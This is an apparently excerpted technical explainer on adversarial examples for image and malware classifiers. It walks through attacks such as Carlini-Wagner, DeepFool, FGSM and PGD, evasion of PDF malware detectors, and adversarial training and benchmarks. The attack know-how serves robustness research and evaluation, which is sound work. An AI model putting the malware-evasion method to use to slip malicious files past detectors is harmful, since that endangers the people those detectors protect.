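minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with every value between 0 and 1.

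The loss here treats t as the correct class, so minimizing the second term moves the picture towards t, while the first term keeps it near x. If the constant c is large, the picture hardly changes and keeps its label, and if c is small, it changes more than it needs to. The search therefore tries several values of c and keeps the closest picture that the network assigns to t. Szegedy and colleagues specify the smallest c that works, which would be right if c multiplied the loss. Here c multiplies the distance term, so the largest c that works gives the closest picture. If the loss were convex, meaning that its graph was a single bowl, this procedure would find the exact minimum. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so Szegedy and colleagues describe their results as approximations.

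They found a visually similar adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. On six MNIST classifiers, the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training set to zero was between 0.058 and 0.14. These figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel, and multiplying them by √784 = 28 gives L2 lengths of about 1.6 to 3.9. The classifier that needed the largest distortion was a linear one trained with an extreme penalty on large weights. It was also the least accurate, with a test error of 20%. A similar classifier with a light penalty had a test error of 7.4% and needed a distortion of 0.062.

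Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the size of the adversarial perturbations, left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. The direction of a change seems to matter far more than its size, which is easiest to see in a classifier small enough to solve by hand.

### A classifier with four pixels

Suppose a classifier multiplies four pixels by the weights w = (2, −1, 1, −2) and adds the results to get a score, with no offset. Its answer is "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. For the image x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.3, so the answer is "A". The boundary between the two answers is the set of images with a score of exactly zero.

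A perturbation δ changes the score by 2δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₃ − 2δ₄, and the attacker needs this change to be −0.3. For a given L2 length, the score falls most when δ points directly against the weights, so δ = −a·w. This lowers the score by a × (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 10a, so a = 0.03. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so the attacker can move every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. This lowers the score by (2 + 1 + 1 + 2)ε = 6ε, so ε = 0.05. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, so the attacker can minimize it by changing only a pixel whose weight has the largest absolute value. Lowering the first pixel by 0.15 is enough.

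| Norm | Smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.06, +0.03, −0.03, +0.06) | 0.3/√10 ≈ 0.095 |
| L∞ | (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05, +0.05) | 0.3/6 = 0.05 |
| L1 | (−0.15, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3/2 = 0.15 |

The smallest perturbation has size 1 in L0, because changing any one of the four pixels far enough alters the classifier's answer. All of these perturbations keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. If the first pixel had started at 0, the attacker couldn't have darkened it, and the other pixels would have had to change more.

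At the boundary the score is zero and the two answers tie, so the attacker has to go slightly past it. Multiplying one of these perturbations by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number, gives a score of 0.3 − 0.3(1 + η) = −0.3η, which is negative however small η is. With η = 0.02, the L2 perturbation grows from 0.095 to 0.097, the score becomes −0.006 and the answer becomes "B". Since η can always be made smaller, there is no smallest perturbation that produces "B". The minimum distance means the limit, 0.095, which the attacker can get as close to as desired.

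### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends this calculation to neural networks. It treats the network as linear, takes the step that would be right for a linear network, and repeats this from the new position. With two classes, each round goes as follows.

1. Compute the score at the current image and the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.
2. Use the gradient as the weights of a linear classifier, and find the shortest step to its boundary by the formula from the four-pixel example.
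3. Take the step. If the network still gives the old answer, start again.

With more classes, the method does the calculation for every wrong class in each round and steps towards whichever boundary appears nearest.

A classifier with one pixel x and the curved score x² − 0.25, whose boundary is at x = 0.5, illustrates the procedure. At the starting point x = 0.9, the score is 0.56 and its slope is 1.8, so the first step reduces x by 0.56/1.8 ≈ 0.311, to 0.589. The second step reduces it to 0.507 and the third to 0.50004. Further steps bring the image closer to the boundary but never across it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end, which here moves x to 0.492 and changes the classifier's answer.

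On a laptop of the time, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image for a small MNIST network, while the method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds. DeepFool's perturbations were also slightly smaller, averaging 20% of the image's L2 length, compared with 25% for the earlier method. On GoogLeNet, a larger ImageNet network, DeepFool's average was 0.19%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't claim that DeepFool reaches the true minimum. It is greedy, meaning that it takes the step that looks best each time without considering where that leads, so it may miss a place where a curved boundary comes closer to x.

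### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty and asked which version works best. They minimise ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ), where g is zero or less exactly when the classifier answers t. The constant c now multiplies the error term, so a larger c gives more weight to changing the answer.

They compared seven choices of g on MNIST, and the best gave distances about three times smaller than the worst. The best was

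g(x′) = max(largest raw score of any class other than t − raw score of t, 0),

where the raw scores, or logits, are the numbers that go into the softmax. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which most earlier attacks had used. The reason lies in the softmax. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, small changes to the picture hardly affect the softmax output, so the gradient of the loss near the starting image was around one millionth. The constant c has to be enormous for the search to move at all. Close to the boundary the gradient grows to about a half, and the same enormous c then drives the picture towards the target class with no regard for distance. The raw scores change almost in a straight line along the way, so a single value of c suits the whole journey.

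The four-pixel classifier shows the effect of c. With squared L2 length as the distance and the score itself as the error term, the attacker minimises ‖δ‖² + c·max(score, 0). For c = 0.04 the best perturbation is (−0.04, +0.02, −0.02, +0.04), which lowers the score only to 0.1. Lowering it further would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the penalty term. At c = 0.06 the best perturbation reaches the boundary, and it stays there for any larger c. On a real network, a large c puts too little weight on distance in the first steps. In the MNIST experiments the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving the range. In their comparison of penalties they tried 20 values of c per attack and took 10,000 gradient steps for each.

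The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by a change of variable. It sets each value of the altered picture to ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1) and searches over the numbers vᵢ. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays in range whatever vᵢ is. If the attack instead cut off values that leave the range, the search could get stuck, because a value far outside the range has a gradient of zero and gradient steps would no longer change it.

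The L0 and L∞ norms need workarounds. L0 has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, resets it to its original value and keeps it fixed, then repeats until the L2 attack finds no adversarial example. A plain L∞ penalty acts only on the largest change, so the search can alternate between two pixels without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

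All three attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean distance for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest, in that order. The ImageNet tests used only 100 of the 1,000 classes as targets.

| Data set | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 1.36 / 1.76 / 2.60 | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.0092 / 0.013 / 0.019 |
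| ImageNet | 48 / 410 / 5,200 | 0.32 / 0.96 / 2.22 | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.01 |

These networks had no defence, and even for the hardest class, the mean L∞ distances are below the usual limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. The rows aren't directly comparable, because an ImageNet picture has 114 times as many pixels as an MNIST one. Changing 410 pixels in an ImageNet picture alters a much smaller share of it than changing 16 pixels in an MNIST digit.

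Computers store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A change of 0.004 is a single step on that scale, so rounding to whole steps can undo an attack this small. Carlini and Wagner round their results and, if rounding makes an attack fail, adjust single pixels until it works again. Almost all of the digits altered by their L2 attack look the same as the originals. The exception they mention is a 7 altered to be classified as a 6, where the change is visible.

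### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presents the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original image x, however far it is from x. The attack then moves this image towards x while keeping the label different. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one starts from any picture that the classifier assigns to the target class.

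Each round has two moves.

1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to x the same, as if moving over the surface of a sphere with x at its centre. Ask the classifier for its answer, and discard the step if the answer has gone back to the original.
2. If the step survived, move slightly towards x and ask again. Keep this move too if the answer is still different.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. At a small enough scale the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the random steps should land on the side where the classifier's answer changes. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It stops when it can no longer get closer to x.

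In one example, the target class is "Dalmatian" and x is a photograph of a tiger cat. The search starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian, which the network labels correctly. Brendel and colleagues note that the label of an "adversarial" image in their sense may make perfect sense to people, as it does here. After about 10,000 queries, the picture shows a cat with no trace of the dog, but the network still answers "Dalmatian". The procedure never checks what the picture shows, and the correct answer becomes a mistake as the image moves closer to x.

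The method needs only the classifier's final answer, not its gradients or scores, but it uses many more queries. On an ImageNet network it used about 1.2 million, while the Carlini and Wagner attack used 16,000 queries and the same number of gradient computations, and DeepFool used 7 queries and 37 gradients. All three found altered images at similar distances from the originals. Later methods try to use fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions of change by testing both at the same distance from x. If only one of them changes the answer, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't have to locate the boundary exactly in either direction.

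Brendel and colleagues' comparison also reversed an earlier ranking. Carlini and Wagner had measured a mean L2 distance of 0.85 for DeepFool on CIFAR-10, five times the 0.17 of their own attack. Brendel and colleagues used the same network design, and their medians work out at about 0.13 for DeepFool and 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The results may differ because a few bad cases raise a mean more than a median, and it may also matter that Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool. Either way, the measured distance depends on the program used to measure it as well as on the network.

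### Comparing attacks on equal terms

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most of which had defences. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries and gradient computations in total per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest distance that any attack found. An attack that matches that distance on every image scores 100%.

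The best recent method for L0 is σ-zero, also from 2024. It scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet with about 1,000 queries and 1,000 gradients per image, whereas Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs a full L2 search to eliminate each pixel. Three of the researchers behind the benchmark also developed σ-zero, though they have published the code for others to check. DDN led in L2, with 92.9% on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of the top methods use the gradient only for the direction of a step and set its length separately, and the leaders shorten their steps as the search goes on. In L∞, the top attacks on CIFAR-10 were designed for a fixed limit, and Cinà and colleagues ran them repeatedly to find the smallest limit at which they succeed.

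The older attacks did less well. DeepFool was among the five worst in L2 on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it stops as soon as the answer changes and leaves most of its allowed passes unused. The Carlini and Wagner attack was not in the top five for L2, but most versions of it are meant to run 10,000 steps for each value of c, and here the whole search was limited to 2,000 passes.

Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. One attack scored 90.9% in L1 in its authors' version but about 26% in a widely available library, whose version restarted the search five times and so ran out of passes. The benchmark also checks for faulty code by running attacks with no limit on distance. Every attack should then succeed on every image, because it can replace the image with one the classifier labels differently, but one implementation succeeded on only 38%.

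### Why the result is only an upper bound

Finding a perturbation of length 0.5 that changes the classifier's answer proves that the minimum is at most 0.5. Failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that 0.5 is the minimum, because a better search might succeed. Published minimum distances for a given network can therefore only fall as attacks improve.

The exact minimum is hard to compute. Dalvi and colleagues proved this for their spam filter, while Szegedy and colleagues state without proof that the problem is hard for neural networks. The difficulty is visible in networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units are "on", meaning their input is positive, the raw scores are linear in the pixels and the nearest boundary is easy to find, much as in the four-pixel example. But the last two hidden layers of Carlini and Wagner's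 MNIST network have 400 such units, which allow 2^400 patterns of on and off, or about 10^120, before counting the earlier layers. Many of these patterns never occur, and the count doesn't rule out a faster method, but there are far too many to check one by one.

Gradient methods check very few of these regions, and which one a search ends in depends on where it starts, so Carlini and Wagner start from several random points near x. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image and got two different altered images, at similar distances from the original.

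A weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is, as happened with a defence called defensive distillation. The defender trains a second network on the scores of a first, dividing the raw scores by a constant such as 100 before the softmax, and removes the division when the network goes into use. This cut the success rate of earlier attacks from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that removing the division made the raw scores about 100 times larger. This pushed the softmax outputs so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient these attacks relied on rounded to zero in the computer's arithmetic. Carlini and Wagner's own attack uses the raw scores, and it succeeded on every image. For a random target, the defence raised the mean L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The Boundary Attack, which needs no gradient, also broke the defence.

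Showing that the minimum is at least some value requires a proof that no smaller perturbation changes the classifier's answer. Carlini and Wagner considered this substantially harder than finding an attack, and every attempt they knew of in 2016 relied on approximations.

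## Fixing the largest allowed change and maximising the error

A minimum-distance attack goes as far as it needs to and reports the distance. Researchers can also fix the distance beforehand and see how much damage an attacker can do within it. They choose a norm and a limit ε, and the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves this problem:

- maximise loss(x + δ, y), where y is the label of the starting image x,
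- subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,
- with every value xᵢ + δᵢ between 0 and 1.

A targeted attacker minimises loss(x + δ, t) instead, where t is the chosen wrong class.

A fixed limit rules out replacing the cat with a dog, because two unrelated photographs differ by far more than a typical limit allows. The result now depends on how the classifier behaves on images close to the cat photograph, so robust accuracy can differ between useful classifiers. A perfect classifier has 100% robust accuracy if no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

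A limit that is too large causes the same problem as having no limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under an L∞ limit of 0.7. Once the limit reaches 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the grey value, 0.5. The classifier gives the grey picture only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The earlier paper reported 70% because it tested with a weak attack that didn't find the grey picture.

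The attacker maximises the loss because it has a useful gradient, but a high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class. Suppose one allowed perturbation gives the correct class 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The answer is still right, and the loss is 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, so the answer is wrong but the loss is 0.80. An attack that returns the perturbation with the highest loss will return the first one and be counted as a failure, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

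### Malicious files with a limited number of edits

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (presented in 2013 and put online in 2017), sets a maximum distance between the original and altered inputs, whereas Szegedy and colleagues minimised that distance in 2013. The classifier gives each input a score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and minimises g(x) while keeping the distance from x⁰ at or below the maximum, d_max.

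Biggio and colleagues have the attacker push the score as low as the limit allows, because the defender could catch an altered input that scores just below zero by moving the threshold slightly. The limit represents the attacker's effort, or how much the input can change before it stops serving its purpose.

Their method follows the gradient downhill in small steps. Whenever a step goes beyond d_max, it moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region. In a demonstration on MNIST, a linear classifier separated 3s from 7s, and the attacker could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000 on a scale from 0 to 255. That is an L1 limit of about 19.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The classifier reliably mistook the altered 3s for 7s, even though the resemblance was only faint.

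In the main experiment, classifiers judged PDF files by counting keywords in each file's structure. Adding a keyword is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a limit of d_max. Biggio and colleagues plotted the share of malicious files that each classifier missed as d_max rose from 0 to 50. The value at 0 is the ordinary error rate. Linear classifiers missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions.

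Neural networks seemed much safer in this test. Their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulls the file towards known legitimate files, which restarted the search and made the attack far more successful. The networks had looked safe partly because the search had failed. The same thing happened with defensive distillation a few years later.

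Their formulation covers two classes. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review that builds on the same work, describes an extension to many classes, in which the attacker maximises the classifier's confidence either in any wrong class or in a chosen one.

### The fast gradient sign method

For a linear classifier, the fixed-limit problem has an exact solution. The four-pixel classifier gave the starting image a score of 0.3, which means "A". An attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can lower that score by at most 6ε.

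With ε = 0.03, the lowest score any allowed perturbation can produce is 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12. The answer is still "A", so the classifier is provably robust at this image for this limit. With ε = 0.06, the lowest score is 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, and the answer becomes "B".

For any linear classifier, the best perturbation is −ε·sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1, −1 or 0 according to whether it is positive, negative or zero. It lowers the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* writes this amount as εmn, where n is the number of values in the picture and m is the average size of a weight. Because the amount grows with n, many tiny changes can add up to a large one. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, and changing each by 1/255 in this way lowers the score by about 590m. In a picture with four values, the same change to each lowers it by less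 than 0.02m.

Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size and each value goes up or down at random, the typical shift grows with √n rather than n. For the 150,528 values, it is about 1.5 times the weight, 388 times smaller than the attacker's shift. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues' classifier still classified many digits correctly under heavy random noise, although much smaller adversarial perturbations fooled it.

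However, the score of the unaltered picture is also a sum over n values, so a larger picture helps the attacker only if that score grows more slowly than the attacker's shift. The formula shows that a linear classifier can be vulnerable to tiny changes, but a large input doesn't guarantee it.

To attack a neural network, the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, treats it as linear and uses the gradient in place of the weights:

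x* = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The attacker adds the step to raise the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, not its size, because an L∞ limit lets every pixel move by the full ε. Under an L2 limit, the attacker would add the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

FGSM needs only one gradient per image. For logistic regression, which uses a fixed curve to turn a linear score into a probability, FGSM finds the change within the limit that increases the error most. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% when telling 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. Under the same limit, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

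*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* takes the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and if this explanation is strictly true, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay on different pieces, and that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This refutes the strict version of the explanation. A looser version could survive, because neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes, and FGSM only needs most of the gradient's signs to stay the same between the image and its FGSM version.

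### Projected gradient descent

Where the loss curves, the gradient signs at the starting image may be wrong for part of the way, so one large step can miss much better perturbations. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Despite the name, the attacker uses gradient ascent to increase the loss. With an L∞ limit, PGD works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the limit, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to every value of the picture.
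2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture, and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the result. A value that is now more than ε from where it began goes back to the edge of its range, and a value below 0 or above 1 goes to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, each round computes xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓ loss(xᵗ, y))), where Π stands for the clipping.

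Suppose a pixel has a value of 5 on the scale from 0 to 255, the limit is ε = 8 and the step size is α = 2. The limit would allow values from −3 to 13, but brightness can't be negative, so the range is 0 to 13. If the random start puts the pixel at 8 and raising it keeps increasing the loss, it goes to 10, then 12, then 14, which is clipped to 13. If changes to other pixels later reverse the sign of the gradient for this one, its value comes down again. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

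Mądry and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10, against a network they had trained to resist PGD. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing it with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01, a similarly trained network had 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits and 95.6% under FGSM. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under forty steps of PGD, and to 89.3% under a hundred steps from each of twenty random starts.

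A method that follows the gradient uphill can end on a peak that isn't the highest. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few test images. The runs ended at many different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points within the limit, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that an isolated, much higher peak might exist that PGD would hardly ever find.

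### Training against the worst allowed picture

Mądry and colleagues wanted a good attack mainly so that they could train against it. They write the aim of training as

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training applied to the attacked pictures. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of training pictures, runs PGD on them against the current network, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels. The next batch faces a slightly different network, so the trainer has to run the attack again.

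A fixed limit suits adversarial training better than a minimum-distance search. The trainer assumes that the original label still applies within the limit, so every allowed picture can serve as a training example. If the worst loss within the limit is small enough, no allowed perturbation can change the classifier's answer. A minimum-distance search may have to change the picture so much that the original label is no longer right. It can also be far too slow to repeat for every training picture, as the Carlini and Wagner attack would be, whereas training with seven steps of PGD takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

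For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies training on the worst picture, even though a different picture may be the worst once the parameters change. Under the theorem, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the parameters equals the gradient of the loss at the picture where the maximum occurs. Networks with ReLU units aren't smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments in which the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

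For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be calculated without a search. The most an attacker can reduce the margin by which the right answer wins is exactly ε·Σ|wᵢ|, so training against the attack means subtracting this amount from every margin during training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that, unlike the common penalty on large weights, which never goes away, this subtraction has little effect once the margins are large enough.

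In the same paper, training networks on equal parts FGSM and ordinary pictures cut the error rate on FGSM pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, a network trained on FGSM pictures learns to handle that narrow set of pictures and has no resistance to PGD.

Single-step training is still attractive because it takes little compute, but models trained this way can still suddenly lose their resistance to attacks, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The base method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The only method in the comparison that did better uses several attack steps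 per picture and takes several times as much compute.

The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but gave every picture the same answer when trained against PGD. No attack can change a constant answer, so it may be the best solution to the min-max formula that a small network can reach.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

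PGD's result depends on its step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts. A researcher who tests a new defence with poor settings gets a robustness score that is too high. In 2020 Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and used it to retest more than 50 published defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, the original papers had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

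Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the usual loss. The other uses a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's raw score and the highest other raw score by another gap between raw scores, so multiplying all the raw scores by 100, as defensive distillation in effect did, does not change this loss. The third attack, FAB, searches for a small perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and counts as successful if that perturbation is within the limit. The fourth, Square, tries random square-shaped changes without using a gradient and keeps those that help. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

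RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep the attacks a meaningful test, it admits only defences that give the same output every time and don't run their own optimisation before classifying an image. Next to the AutoAttack score, it lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found within the limit, because an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, may lower accuracy further than AutoAttack does.

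An adaptive attack changed the order at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation to trained networks that replaces a feature's value with its average whenever the two are close. This raised the record accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operation has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value, which hides information from attacks that rely on gradients. This adaptive attack used a substitute gradient and lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without the operation. The same thing happened with a second CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, and again on CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with a hundred classes.

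The original network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, therefore ranks first on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended classifiers from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. All limits below are in L∞.

| Data set and limit | Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
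|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD has held up fairly well on their own network. After years of stronger attacks, the network's listed accuracy is 44.04%, compared with 45.8% in their paper.

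The leading network misclassifies about 6 of every 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures without any attack. An attacker who changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 can make it fail on another 20. Some of those 20 failures may not show a flaw in the network, since *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that people also misread many of the altered pictures that its best network got wrong.

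The ImageNet figure comes from AutoAttack and could be too high for the same reason as the CIFAR-10 figure. The record before Amini and colleagues applied their operation was 59.56%, which may be more reliable. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports an L∞ robust accuracy of 71.0% for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images, but Bunzel's comparison of 30 ImageNet classifiers does not include that network.

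Progress since 2024 has been slow. Bunzel noted in 2026 that the newest classifier on the leaderboard dated from 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improved a smaller CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 67.31% to 67.86%, which is still well below the record. The improved network's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.17%.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 points above the most robust networks. Part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data. When Bunzel compared defended networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

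### Attacks outside the limit

The leading CIFAR-10 score applies only to that test set and to changes of at most 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Rotating a photograph or turning one black pixel white could make the network misclassify it. That would be a real mistake, but it wouldn't show that the score is wrong, because the score doesn't cover such changes. Showing that would require perturbations within 8/255 that the earlier attacks missed. The adaptive attack lowered the score of Amini and colleagues by finding such perturbations.

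A classifier that is robust within a fixed limit may still fail its users, because attackers can exceed that limit. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with ε = 0.3 and then attacked it with other limits. Its accuracy held up to 0.3 and dropped sharply soon after.

Resistance in one norm can carry over to another, though the formula doesn't guarantee it. The same MNIST network kept quite good accuracy under L2 perturbations of length 4.5, enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white. Mądry and colleagues measured this with PGD, so a better attack might lower the accuracy. On ImageNet, Wang's networks were trained only against L∞ perturbations, but they improved on the best earlier L∞-trained networks by about 14 points against L2 perturbations and 13 against L1.

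## How the two formulations relate and what each one reports

Exact solutions to the two problems would carry the same information. Write d(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel x, and set d(x) = 0 if it already mislabels the unaltered image. If the limit ε is smaller than d(x), no allowed perturbation succeeds, and if it is d(x) or more, at least one does. The list of distances therefore gives the robust accuracy for every limit at once:

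robust accuracy at ε = the share of test images with d(x) > ε.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its ranking of defences on this formula. Conversely, solving the fixed-limit problem for every ε would give every distance, because d(x) is the smallest limit at which a fixed-limit attack succeeds on x.

The two formulations are equivalent only if the fixed-limit attacker maximises a quantity that shows whether the classifier errs. Log loss can fail here because, as the previous section showed, the perturbation with the highest log loss can leave the answer correct even though another allowed perturbation changes it. *Wild Patterns* has the attacker maximise the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. That difference is positive exactly when the classifier errs, so its maximum shows whether any perturbation within ε causes an error.

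Real attacks only approximate these solutions. A minimum-distance attack returns a distance of at least d(x), so its curve of robust accuracy against ε lies on or above the true curve. A fixed-limit attack that misses a successful perturbation also overestimates robust accuracy. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image brings the curve closer to the true one.

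### Two classifiers and ten images

Suppose classifiers A and B both label the same ten images correctly, and these are the smallest successful L∞ perturbations, in units of 1/255:

- A: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9
- B: 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7

Counting the distances above each limit gives the two curves.

| Limit ε (units of 1/255) | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
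| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 50% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 3, B wins by 100% to 50%, but at ε = 8, the usual CIFAR-10 limit, A wins by 50% to 0%. A also has the higher median distance, 6 to 5.5, although none of its images has a distance near 6. If just one of A's distances fell from 9 to 3, A's median would drop from 6 to 3.

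The mean distance is 5.4 for both classifiers. It equals the area under the curve, because each image adds to the curve's height only up to its own distance. In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) propose a single score that takes this area up to a chosen largest ε and divides it by that ε. With a largest ε of 8/255, B scores 0.68 and A scores 0.61, and they tie when the largest ε is 9/255 or more. This score therefore also depends on a chosen limit, though less sharply than accuracy at a single ε does.

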